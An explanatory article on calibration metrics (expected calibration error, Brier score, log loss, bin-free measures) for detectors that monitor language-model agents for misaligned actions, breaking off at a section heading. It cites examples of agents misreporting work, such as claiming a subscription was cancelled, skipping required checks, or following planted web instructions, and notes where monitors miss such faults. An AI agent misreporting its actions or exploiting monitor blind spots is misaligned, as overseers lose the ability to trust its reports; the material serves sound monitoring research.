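# Calibration metrics for detectors of misaligned actions by language model agents

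## What does a misalignment detector's confidence mean?

A misalignment detector is a program that judges whether an AI agent's action departs from what the user asked for or would accept. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as calling tools, clicking through web pages, editing files or spending money. Most detectors are also language models, and many attach a number to their judgment, such as a probability of 0.9 that the action is misaligned. Calibration metrics measure how closely these probabilities match the share of actions that are actually misaligned. If a detector gives 0.9 to a hundred actions and about ninety of them are misaligned, its confidence at that score is accurate. If only fifty are misaligned, a user who blocks all hundred will block fifty good actions instead of the ten they expected.

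Papers also call a detector a monitor, a judge or a guard model. A run (often "trajectory" in papers) is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. A detector may judge a whole run or a single action within it.

### A wrong purchase

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) gives an example from an online shop. A user wants blackout shades measuring 66 × 66 inches, but the agent picks custom-sized blackout shades and is about to click "Buy Now". The click itself looks ordinary, since every successful purchase ends with the same one. The agent made its mistake earlier, when it chose the product, and a detector can find that mistake only by comparing the run with the request.

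The detector InferAct receives the request and the agent's run up to the click that would make the purchase, so it cannot see the consequences. It first shows a language model the agent's behaviour and asks what task the agent seems to be carrying out. A second prompt asks whether completing that task would also fulfil the real request. This test works in only one direction. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench does not fulfil a request for a grey one with metal legs, and buying shades of the wrong size does not fulfil a request for a particular size.

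InferAct runs only when the agent attempts an action that Fang and colleagues listed in advance as having serious consequences. In the shop, that action is "Buy Now". If InferAct flags the action, the user gets an alert, makes the final decision and can tell the agent what to correct.

In other systems, software acts on the detector's verdict. The User Alignment Critic in the Chrome browser vetoes misaligned actions and sends feedback to the model that plans the agent's steps; after repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user (The Hacker News, *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome*, 2025). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). These systems leave the user out because users who must approve every command stop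 paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Detectors also differ in how much information they receive. Google gives its critic only metadata about the proposed action so that malicious text on a web page cannot reach it directly, and accepts that the critic has less context as a result. A detector that receives only metadata could catch the wrong shades only if the metadata included the size.

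### What counts as misaligned

What counts as a misaligned action depends on how a study labels its data, and the labels differ considerably between studies. Fang and colleagues label shopping and question-answering runs by comparing the end of the run with a known correct answer, so "misaligned" means that the agent failed to deliver what the user requested. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) labels single actions by agents that operate a computer. It counts an action as aligned if the action serves the user's instruction (and not, say, an instruction planted in a web page), has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. This definition makes a harmless detour into an unrelated application misaligned, but an honest attempt at the task can still be aligned if it fails.

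If an agent searches diligently for the answer to a question but gets it wrong, Fang and colleagues would label the final answer misaligned. The same answer could well count as not misaligned under Ning and colleagues' definition, because it was a genuine attempt. A detector's misalignment probability of 0.8 for this answer therefore means quite different things depending on which definition the reader has in mind.

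A third kind of label records whether the agent followed the required procedure. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where the agent must confirm that a customer is eligible for a refund before issuing one. If the agent skips that check but refunds the correct amount, the run is labeled faulty, even though it would count as correct if only the outcome were judged.

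Even descriptions of a single product can differ on what its classifier detects. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that looks for potentially destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files. The documentation that Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that decides whether an action matches what the user asked for. Buying the wrong shades would fail to match the request without being destructive.

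A sensible doubt can count as an error, depending on how the action is labelled. In one household task in Fang and colleagues' study, the user wanted an apple heated and put in the fridge. The agent did this correctly, but a detector built on GPT-4 Turbo gave a high misalignment score because the apple might have needed slicing first. This was a false alarm under the study's labels, though Fang and colleagues remark that such considerations could be valuable in real use. With a different label, the same score might have been right.

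### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain a detector's confidence in four common ways.

The first method uses the probability of the answer token. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Fang and colleagues show the model the request and the run, ask whether the run is "A. True" or "B. False", and take the probability of "B. False" as the score. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that such methods need only one run of the model but require access to its token probabilities, which a detector built on a closed commercial model may not have.

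Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number in its reply. This works with any model that returns text and adds little overhead, but models tend to give high, round figures, as Lin and colleagues note in their survey. Mohammadi's prompt told the model not to default to a round number, yet a detector built on an 8-billion-parameter model still gave a confidence of 0.90 in 89% of its verdicts.

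Vote share comes from asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and counting the answers. If the model judges the purchase misaligned in four of five samples, the score is 0.8. The score is coarse because five votes allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Sampling is also slow. Mohammadi's detector took 30.2 seconds per run with three samples, compared with 10.4 for a single pass. Vote share also measures how repeatable a judgment is, which can differ from how likely it is to be right. The detector missed 42 runs in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply, and in 32 of them none of the three samples flagged the run.

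The remaining method scores each step of the run separately and combines the results. Fang and colleagues ask the model how likely each step is to be correct and try four ways to combine the answers: the minimum, the maximum, the mean and the product. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a shopping run has four steps with stated probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.60 of being correct. Subtracting each combined figure from 1 gives the misalignment probability:

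| Way of combining | Run is correct | Run is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The four step judgments are the same in every row, but the purchase goes from almost certainly fine to slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

All four methods produce a number between 0 and 1, but none guarantees that the number matches an actual frequency, so the match has to be measured.

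### Two events that one number can describe

Suppose the detector returns 0.92 for the purchase of the shades. This could be a misalignment probability, meaning there is a 92% chance that the purchase is misaligned. It could also be a verdict confidence, the chance that the detector's yes-or-no verdict is right, in which case we need to know the verdict to interpret it. If the verdict was "aligned", a verdict confidence of 0.92 implies a misalignment probability of 0.08.

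Mohammadi's detectors report verdict confidence. The prompt asks the model for the probability that its "own verdict is correct", on a scale from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1.0. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, though nothing else in the run mentioned one. The detector went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and judged the run clean with confidence 0.92. A reader who mistook 0.92 for the probability of misalignment would think the detector had caught the fault, when in fact it had missed it.

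Converting from one to the other is easy. If the verdict is "misaligned", the misalignment probability equals the verdict confidence; if the verdict is "aligned", it is 1 minus the verdict confidence. But a detector can do well on verdict confidence and badly on the converted number, because errors of opposite sign can cancel when one pools the two verdicts. Here is an invented case with 100 purchases and a verdict confidence of 0.9 throughout:

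| Verdict | Purchases | Verdict right | Implied misalignment probability | Share really misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 50 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aligned | 50 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The detector is right 90 times in 100, which matches its verdict confidence, but its misalignment probabilities are 0.1 too high in both rows. If the misalignment probabilities match the frequencies at every value, and the verdict is always the likelier of the two options, then the verdict confidence matches its frequencies too. Anyone comparing calibration figures from two studies therefore has to check which of the two numbers each study scored.

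### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

A detector's misalignment probabilities are calibrated if, for every value *p* that the detector gives,

P(misaligned | score = *p*) = *p*.

A detector is calibrated if, among all the actions that receive the score *p*, a share *p* is misaligned. If 200 purchases score 0.3, for example, 60 of them must be misaligned. Lin and colleagues state the same condition for the event "the prediction is correct", and that version applies to verdict confidence.

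Calibration is a property of groups of actions. If a detector gives an agent's purchase of shades a score of 0.3, the shades either fit the request or they don't, and neither outcome can show that 0.3 was the wrong score. Calibration also depends on which actions and which label are used, so a detector can be calibrated on shopping runs and badly miscalibrated on household ones.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Lin and colleagues give the standard example of a predictor that always outputs the overall average. It is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one case from another. In the shopping task of Fang and colleagues, 182 runs failed and 90 succeeded, excluding those in which the agent got stuck. A detector that gave every one of these runs a score of 0.67 would be calibrated on that set, apart from rounding, but it would not help a user tell which runs had failed.

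Such a constant detector lacks discrimination, the ability to give misaligned actions higher scores than aligned ones. One measure of discrimination pairs every misaligned action with every aligned one and takes the fraction of pairs in which the misaligned action scores higher. Suppose two wrong purchases score 0.8 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so discrimination is 0.75. Random scores would average 0.5. Halving all four scores would not change their order or the 0.75, but it would change every probability the detector outputs. Good discrimination is therefore not evidence of calibration either.

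What a detector sees limits how well it can discriminate between faulty and clean runs. One of Mohammadi's detectors read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four of the six types of fault in the test, the faulty run ends with exactly the same reply as the clean run Mohammadi made it from. The detector flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. In all 151 pairs that Mohammadi could compare, both runs received the same verdict with the same confidence. No adjustment of the scores could separate them, because the detector read identical text both times.

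The base rate is the share of actions or runs in a set that are misaligned. It was 67% in the shopping runs above and 44% in the labelled actions of Ning and colleagues. In Mohammadi's test it was 75%, because the test was designed to have 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. These rates depend on how researchers built the test and how capable the agent was, so they may differ from the rate in ordinary use.

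A detector's calibration can depend heavily on the base rate of faulty runs, as Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter detector shows. It flagged 397 of the 400 test runs, including every clean one, usually with a verdict confidence of 0.90. Its verdicts were right in 297 cases, or 74%, so it was somewhat overconfident. But it was right that often almost entirely because 300 of the runs were faulty. Mohammadi also considers a hypothetical stream in which only 5% of runs are faulty. A detector that flagged nearly everything in that stream would be right about 5% of the time, and its stated confidence might still be 0.90.

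## How is expected calibration error computed for a detector?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between a detector's scores and the frequencies they are supposed to match. Write *c* for the misalignment probability that the detector gives an action, and let *Y* be 1 if the action is misaligned and 0 if it is not. Then

ECE = E | P(*Y* = 1 | *c*) − *c* |.

The probability inside the bars is the share of misaligned actions among actions with score *c*. Subtracting *c* gives the error at that score, the bars remove its sign, and E averages the result over all scores, weighted by how often the detector gives each one. ECE ranges from 0 for a calibrated detector to 1 for a detector that is always certain and always wrong.

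This quantity can't be computed directly from a test set. If the score is a token probability, hardly any two actions share the same value. If just one action scores 0.8314, the observed frequency at that score must be 0 or 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore group predictions with similar scores and compare averages within each group.

### The binned estimate

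The groups are called bins, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and put each action in the bin that contains its score.
2. For each bin *m*, compute the mean score *s*ₘ and the observed frequency *f*ₘ, which is the share of the bin's actions that are misaligned according to the labels.
3. Take the gap between the two, ignoring its sign, and multiply it by the bin's share of all actions, *n*ₘ/*n*.
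4. Add up the results.

As a formula, this is

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) · | *f*ₘ − *s*ₘ |.

Suppose a detector scores 100 actions. It scores 80 of them at 0.10, and 2 of those are misaligned. It scores the other 20 at 0.90, and 12 of those are misaligned.

| Score | Actions | Misaligned | Observed frequency | Gap | Share of actions | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
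| 0.90 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, so the detector's probabilities are off by 12 percentage points on average. The gap at 0.90 is four times as large as the gap at 0.10 but applies to a quarter as many actions, so the two groups contribute equally.

### Reliability diagrams and two related measures

A reliability diagram plots these numbers with one point per bin, using the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points (0.10, 0.025) and (0.90, 0.60) are both below the diagonal, so both scores are too high. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of actions in each bin.

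*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) suggests reading the diagram horizontally, because a developer can change the scores but not the frequencies. Read this way, the point at (0.90, 0.60) is too far to the right, and the detector should have given those actions a score of 0.60.

The diagram does not show how many actions each bin contains, as Guo and colleagues point out. In the example, the point at 0.90 looks much worse than the point at 0.10, though both add the same amount to the ECE. Placing a histogram of the scores below the diagram shows how many actions are in each bin.

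Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.30. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk applications, where users may want to limit the worst error rather than the average. But MCE ignores the size of the bin, so a single action can determine it. If the example included one more action, aligned and with a score of 0.50, that action's bin would have a gap of 0.50. The MCE would rise from 0.30 to 0.50, while the ECE would rise only from 0.120 to 0.124.

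Neither measure shows whether the scores are too high or too low. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) describes expected signed calibration error, which keeps the sign of each gap and ranges from −1 to 1. In the example it is 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.10) + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.90) = −0.12, and the minus sign means the detector overestimates misalignment.

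Gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the signed error, so Sumler and colleagues advise using it alongside ECE. The signed error is the sum of each bin's gap multiplied by the bin's share of the actions, which equals the base rate minus the mean score however the actions are binned. In the example, that is 0.14 − 0.26 = −0.12. The gaps cancel completely if, for instance, half the actions are misaligned and a detector gives every misaligned action a score of 0.1 and every aligned action 0.9. The signed error is then 0 and the ECE is 0.9.

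It is safer to add up the positive and negative gaps separately. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes a family of indices, including one for overconfidence and one for underconfidence.

Researchers use "overconfident" and "underconfident" in different ways. Sumler and colleagues call any point below the diagonal overconfident. Silva Filho and colleagues call a classifier overconfident if its scores are too extreme and underconfident if they are too close to the middle. The point at (0.90, 0.60) is overconfident in both senses. The point at (0.10, 0.025) is overconfident in the first sense because it lies below the diagonal, but underconfident in the second because its score should have been further from the middle. It is clearer to say that a detector overestimates or underestimates misalignment.

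### How the same detector can have an error of zero

ECE can instead be computed from the detector's confidence in its verdicts. A score of 0.10 becomes the verdict "aligned" with confidence 0.90, and a score of 0.90 becomes the verdict "misaligned" with the same confidence, so all 100 verdicts fall in one bin. The detector is right about 78 of the 80 actions it calls aligned and 12 of the 20 it calls misaligned, for an accuracy of 0.90. This equals the mean confidence, so the ECE is 0.

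The detector still makes the same errors. At a confidence of 0.90, 72 of the 80 "aligned" verdicts should be right, but 78 are, a surplus of 6. Of the 20 "misaligned" verdicts, 18 should be right, but only 12 are, a shortfall of 6. All the verdicts share a bin, so the surplus offsets the shortfall before the formula takes the absolute value. When we use misalignment probabilities instead, the two groups fall in separate bins at opposite ends of the scale, and the formula adds the absolute values of their gaps.

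This matters to a user who gets an alert with a confidence of 0.90. They would expect one such alert in ten to be false, but in the example four in ten are. The ECE of 0 correctly describes all verdicts taken together, but a user who has received an alert needs to know how often alerts are right.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021) make this argument in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, using a patient who is told that they probably have a particular disease. The patient wants to know how often people given that diagnosis with that confidence have the disease, not the accuracy of all diagnoses made with that confidence. In their example, a model gives two diagnoses, each half the time and always with confidence 0.6. One is right 20% of the time and the other 100%, so average accuracy is 60%. The usual ECE is therefore 0, although the confidence for each diagnosis is off by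 0.4.

To fix this, they compute the gap separately for each combination of verdict and confidence. The resulting error can never be smaller than the pooled error. For the image classifiers they tested, it was often two to three times as large, depending on the classifier and the number of bins. One of these networks had a bin with an average confidence of 0.545 and nearly the same accuracy, but within that bin it was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

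A misalignment detector has only two possible verdicts, so if it always chooses the likelier one, each pair of verdict and confidence corresponds to one misalignment probability. Gupta and Ramdas's remedy is then equivalent to the first calculation and gives the same ECE of 0.12. Researchers whose detector reports only verdict confidence can therefore publish both figures.

An ECE of 0.02 could describe a detector with accurate misalignment probabilities or one whose false alarms offset its excessive caution elsewhere. A reader can't tell the two apart unless the paper states which number it used to compute the ECE.

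### Where the two conventions come from

Both conventions are called ECE for historical reasons. The comparison they use is much older than machine learning. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges and compared each range with how often it rained. For example, 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%) were followed by rain.

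Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins. Most papers cite their article from the following year, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which defines both measures in the same way. For classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions, they compared the mean predicted probability of "yes" in each bin with the share of cases where the answer was yes. For a detector, the probability of "yes" is the predicted probability that an action is misaligned.

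Guo and colleagues popularized ECE for neural networks, many of which choose among dozens or hundreds of classes. They used only the probability of the chosen class, which corresponds to verdict confidence, and compared it with accuracy. With 15 bins, most of their image and text classifiers had an ECE between 4% and 10%. These percentages aren't comparable to the 0.12 in the example, because the same detector would have an ECE of 0 by their method.

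Gupta and Ramdas note that most papers call Guo and colleagues' version simply "ECE", but some call it "top-label ECE", the name Gupta and Ramdas give to their own stricter measure. A reader therefore has to check the formula or the code to know which quantity a paper reports.

### How to choose the bins

Equal-width bins divide the scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-mass bins contain equal numbers of actions, so they are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that the original definition does not specify which kind to use. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice can change which method ranks best.

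The case for equal-mass bins is that neural networks tend to give high confidences, so one or two equal-width bins often supply most of the ECE. Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins between 10 and 50 to test how much this changed the ranking of several recalibration methods. The rankings were more consistent with equal-mass bins, with a mean rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins. Even with equal-mass bins, the number of bins could change a ranking considerably.

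Wide bins hide errors, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low can cancel within a bin. Silva Filho and colleagues assume that each of Hallenbeck's forecasts sat at the middle of its range. On that assumption, the 86 forecasts below 50% predicted about 24 days of rain, and it rained on 25, so a single bin for all of them has a gap of 0.01. With his original ranges as bins, the average gap for the same forecasts is 0.035. Merging bins can lower the ECE but never raise it. Narrow bins each contain few actions, so chance has more influence on their observed frequencies.

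Many misalignment detectors give only a few distinct scores, because the scores are vote shares or the round numbers that language models tend to state. Details of the calculation that hardly matter for continuous scores can then change the expected calibration error.

ECE can depend on which bin gets a score that falls exactly on a boundary. Guo and colleagues include the upper end of each interval, so with ten bins a score of 0.90 goes in the bin from 0.80 to 0.90. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) includes the lower end, so 0.90 goes in the bin from 0.90 to 1.00. Suppose a detector gives 40 actions a score of 0.90, of which 32 are misaligned, and another 40 a score of 0.95, all of which are misaligned. Under the first rule the two groups fall in different bins, with gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.075. Under the second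 rule they share a bin with a mean score of 0.925 and a misaligned fraction of 0.90, and the ECE is 0.025.

The lowest bin in Guo and colleagues' binning rule excludes 0. This caused no problem in their work, because the probability of the most likely class is never 0. But a detector that computes its misalignment probability from votes gives 0 whenever no sample flags the action. Code that follows the rule literally would leave all of those actions out of every bin, and they may be the majority.

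When many actions have the same score, equal-mass binning splits them arbitrarily. If the 100 actions of the main example are divided into ten bins of ten, the 80 actions with a score of 0.10 fill eight bins, and the order of the file determines which bins contain the 2 misaligned ones. If these land in different bins, each of those bins has a frequency of 0.10 and no gap, and the 80 actions contribute 0.06 to the ECE, as before. If they land in the same bin, its frequency is 0.20, and the contribution rises to 0.08. Sorting the file differently could thus change the ECE from 0.12 to 0.14.

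The simplest solution is to give each distinct score its own bin, which leaves no boundaries to choose. Gupta and Ramdas do this to estimate the ECE of a recalibration method with discrete outputs. In the main example, this approach gives two bins and an ECE of 0.12. It works less well if some scores are rare, since one or two actions in a bin are too few to estimate the true frequency reliably.

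### Equal gaps with unequal consequences

ECE treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same way wherever on the scale it occurs. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object to this in *Beyond ECE*. If verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, the detector makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies. If verdicts with a confidence of 0.55 are right only 50% of the time, it makes about 11% more errors than its confidence implies. Both cases add the same amount to the ECE if they involve equal numbers of verdicts.

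They also prove that ECE can be very low even when a detector makes an extreme error. Suppose one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, has a confidence of 0.999999 and is alone in its bin. It adds less than 0.001 to the ECE. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a measure that divides each error by 1 minus its confidence and averages over all verdicts. It should be about 1 for a calibrated detector, but the wrong verdict in this example would add 1,000 to it.

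Their claim that ECE mostly reflects low-confidence predictions, because those are the most common, is a weaker part of their argument. Nixon and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in neural networks, and Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter detector also gave mostly high confidences. A gap near the top of the scale is also not always more harmful than one lower down, because the harm depends on what the user does with the score.

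Suppose that blocking a good action does four times as much harm as letting a misaligned one through. By the standard rule that Silva Filho and colleagues give, software should then block an action only if its probability of being misaligned is above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. In the main example, the software would block all 20 actions with a score of 0.90, even though only 60% of them are misaligned, which is below the threshold. The error at 0.10 would do no harm, because the score of 0.10 and the real frequency of 0.025 are both below 0.8.

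Now suppose that letting a misaligned action through is 19 times as bad as blocking a good one, which puts the threshold at 0.05. Blocking the 20 actions is now correct. The wrong decisions all come from the group with the smaller gap, the other 80 actions, which the software also blocks but should let through because only 2.5% of them are misaligned.

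## What do the Brier score and other measures add?

In the 100-action example, the detector gives 80 actions a score of 0.10, and 2 of them are misaligned. It gives the other 20 a score of 0.90, and 12 of them are misaligned. Its ECE is 0.12. A constant detector that gives every action the base rate, 0.14, has an ECE of 0. The constant detector is therefore better by ECE alone, even though the first detector gives 12 of the 14 misaligned actions its higher score.

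### Why ECE is not a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose an action is misaligned with probability *p*. The rule is proper if no stated probability *q* has a lower expected penalty than *q* = *p*, and strictly proper if every other *q* has a higher one. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) traces the term "proper" to work on weather forecasts in 1968.

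The absolute difference between the score and the outcome fails this test. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being misaligned. Stating 0.6 gives an expected difference of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, but stating 1 gives only 0.40, so exaggeration pays. The squared difference passes, because its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is 0 only if *q* = *p*. If *p* = 0.6, stating 0.6 now gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 1 gives 0.40.

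ECE compares groups of actions, so it isn't a penalty on a single score, and true probabilities don't always give the lowest expected ECE. Suppose that each of the 80 actions has a 0.025 chance of being misaligned, each of the 20 has a 0.60 chance, and new outcomes are drawn at random. A detector that states these true probabilities will rarely have an ECE of exactly 0, because chance moves the counts of misaligned actions away from 2 and 12. Its expected ECE is about 0.028, compared with about 0.020 for the constant detector.

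Let *A* and *B* be the number of misaligned actions in each of the two groups minus the number expected from the true probabilities. The truthful detector's ECE is (|*A*| + |*B*|)/100. The constant detector has only one group, so its ECE is |*A* + *B*|/100, which can't be larger and is smaller whenever *A* and *B* have opposite signs.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that for the calibration measures known before their own, replacing all the scores by their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. They also give an extreme case where the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two actions share a probability, so with one bin per score, a detector that reports the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3 however many actions there are. A constant score of 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards 0 as the number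 of actions grows. Even a constant slightly off 0.5, which is miscalibrated, gets a lower ECE than the truthful detector.

A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ECE is optimizing the detector for that measure, even though the detector itself isn't trying to game it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) warns that such a measure can favour a less informative predictor just because its probabilities are coarser.

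### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)².

In the example, the 78 aligned actions at 0.10 and the 12 misaligned ones at 0.90 contribute 0.01 each. The 2 misaligned actions at 0.10 and the 8 aligned ones at 0.90 contribute 0.81 each. The total is 0.90 + 8.10 = 9.00, so the Brier score is 0.090. The constant detector's is 0.1204, so it wins on ECE and loses on the Brier score. (Some papers sum over both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

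Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Group the actions by score, and let *s*ₖ be the score of group *k*, *f*ₖ its observed frequency of misalignment, and *b* the base rate. Then

Brier score = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*s*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*f*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

| Part | Calculation | Detector | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.30² | 0.0225 | 0 |
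| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.8 × 0.115² + 0.2 × 0.46² | 0.0529 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.14 × 0.86 | 0.1204 | 0.1204 |
| Brier score | reliability − resolution + uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.1204 |

Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name a high value is bad. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies of misaligned actions lie from the base rate, so it is high for a detector that separates misaligned actions from aligned ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no detector can change it.

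If a developer replaced the scores 0.10 and 0.90 in the table with the observed frequencies 0.025 and 0.60, the reliability term would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.0675. The two groups contribute equally to the ECE, but the 20 high scores supply 80% of the reliability term because it squares each group's gap, and theirs is four times as large.

Raw Brier scores from test sets with different base rates aren't comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate. On a set with 5% misaligned actions, a detector that always outputs 0.05 would score 0.0475, which looks much better than the example detector's 0.090. Ferrer and Ramos therefore divide a detector's score by that of the best constant detector on the same set. The example detector gets 0.090/0.1204 = 0.75. A value above 1 means the detector does worse than a constant, and Ferrer and Ramos advise discarding or recalibrating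 it.

The decomposition needs groups of actions with identical scores. If every action has its own score, the frequency of misaligned actions in each group is 0 or 1, and the resolution term makes almost any detector look perfect at separating misaligned actions from the rest. Ferrer and Ramos avoid this by fitting a recalibration on other data, applying it to the test scores and measuring how much the Brier score falls, which they call calibration loss. If the calibration loss is small, either the detector was already well calibrated or the recalibration method was poor.

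They also prove that no proper scoring rule yields the absolute gap in the ECE formula. So, unlike Murphy's reliability term, ECE can't be subtracted from a total score to find how much discrimination contributed.

### Log loss

Log loss is another strictly proper score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the true label, averaged over all actions. A misaligned action with score *c* contributes −ln *c*, and an aligned one contributes −ln(1 − *c*). In the example, the average is 0.325 for the detector and 0.405 for the constant, so log loss ranks them in the same order as the Brier score.

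The two measures differ most when a detector is confident and wrong:

| Score of a misaligned action | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The squared error can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a miss scored 0.01 from one scored 0.001. Log loss keeps growing as the score of a miss approaches 0, and a single miss with a score of 0 makes the average infinite. This happens easily with vote shares. For example, the 32 invented promises that none of Mohammadi's three samples flagged all had a vote share of 0. A researcher can raise zeros to some minimum, but the log loss then depends on the minimum chosen. Each of those 32 misses contributes 4.6 with a minimum of 0.01 and 6.9 with a minimum of 0.001.

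### Calibration errors without bins

Like ECE, other measures focus on calibration, but they don't use bins, which can make ECE jump when scores change slightly. Suppose a detector scores a misaligned action 0.49 and an aligned one 0.51. If each score has its own bin, the gap between score and outcome is 0.51 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.51. Moving each score by 0.01, to 0.50, puts both actions in the same bin and reduces the ECE to 0.

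The distance to calibration is the smallest average amount the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. For these two actions it is 0.01. The smooth calibration error multiplies each action's error, *Y* − *c*, by a weight between −1 and 1, averages the products, and takes the largest average that any allowed choice of weights can give. Two actions' weights may differ by no more than their scores do. These two actions have nearly equal scores, so their weights are nearly equal and their opposite errors almost cancel, which gives a result of about 0.005. In the 100-action example, where the two scores are far apart and both too high, both measures equal the ECE of 0.12.

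A kernel estimate is closer to ECE. For each score, it estimates the frequency of misalignment from all the actions, giving the most weight to those with nearby scores, and then averages the gaps between the scores and the estimated frequencies. The width of the kernel matters for the same reasons as the width of the bins. Lin and colleagues count kernel estimators among several remedies that each solve only part of the binning problem.

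Removing the bins doesn't remove the advantage of the constant detector. Hartline and colleagues' result covers both the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration. Their replacement is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), which brings bins back in a different form:

1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1 and split the actions into those that score below it and the rest.
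2. In each part, add up the scores, subtract the number of misaligned actions, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, divide by *n*², and average over all positions of the boundary.

In the example, the scores in each group add up to 6 more than the number of misaligned actions. A boundary between 0.10 and 0.90 separates the groups and gives 6² + 6² = 72. Any other boundary leaves them together and gives 12² = 144. The average over all boundaries is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 144 = 86.4, and dividing by 100² gives an ATB of 0.0086.

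Squaring the sums makes true probabilities the best choice. With absolute values, the constant detector gained because |*A* + *B*| is often smaller than |*A*| + |*B*|. With squares it gains nothing, because *A* and *B* are independent and average to zero, so (*A* + *B*)² has the same expected value as *A*² + *B*². But ATB still can't show that a detector is useful, because the constant detector is calibrated and its ATB also goes to 0 as the test set grows.

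*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) makes the same point with a measure that always equals 0, which is worthless even though no forecaster can improve their result by misreporting. Designing a measure that is both truthful and useful is harder when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure in that setting can make honesty exactly optimal and also separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. If, by chance, too few of the actions given some score turn out to be misaligned, a forecaster can raise the proportion by giving that score to later actions that are certain to be misaligned.

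### Measures of ranking

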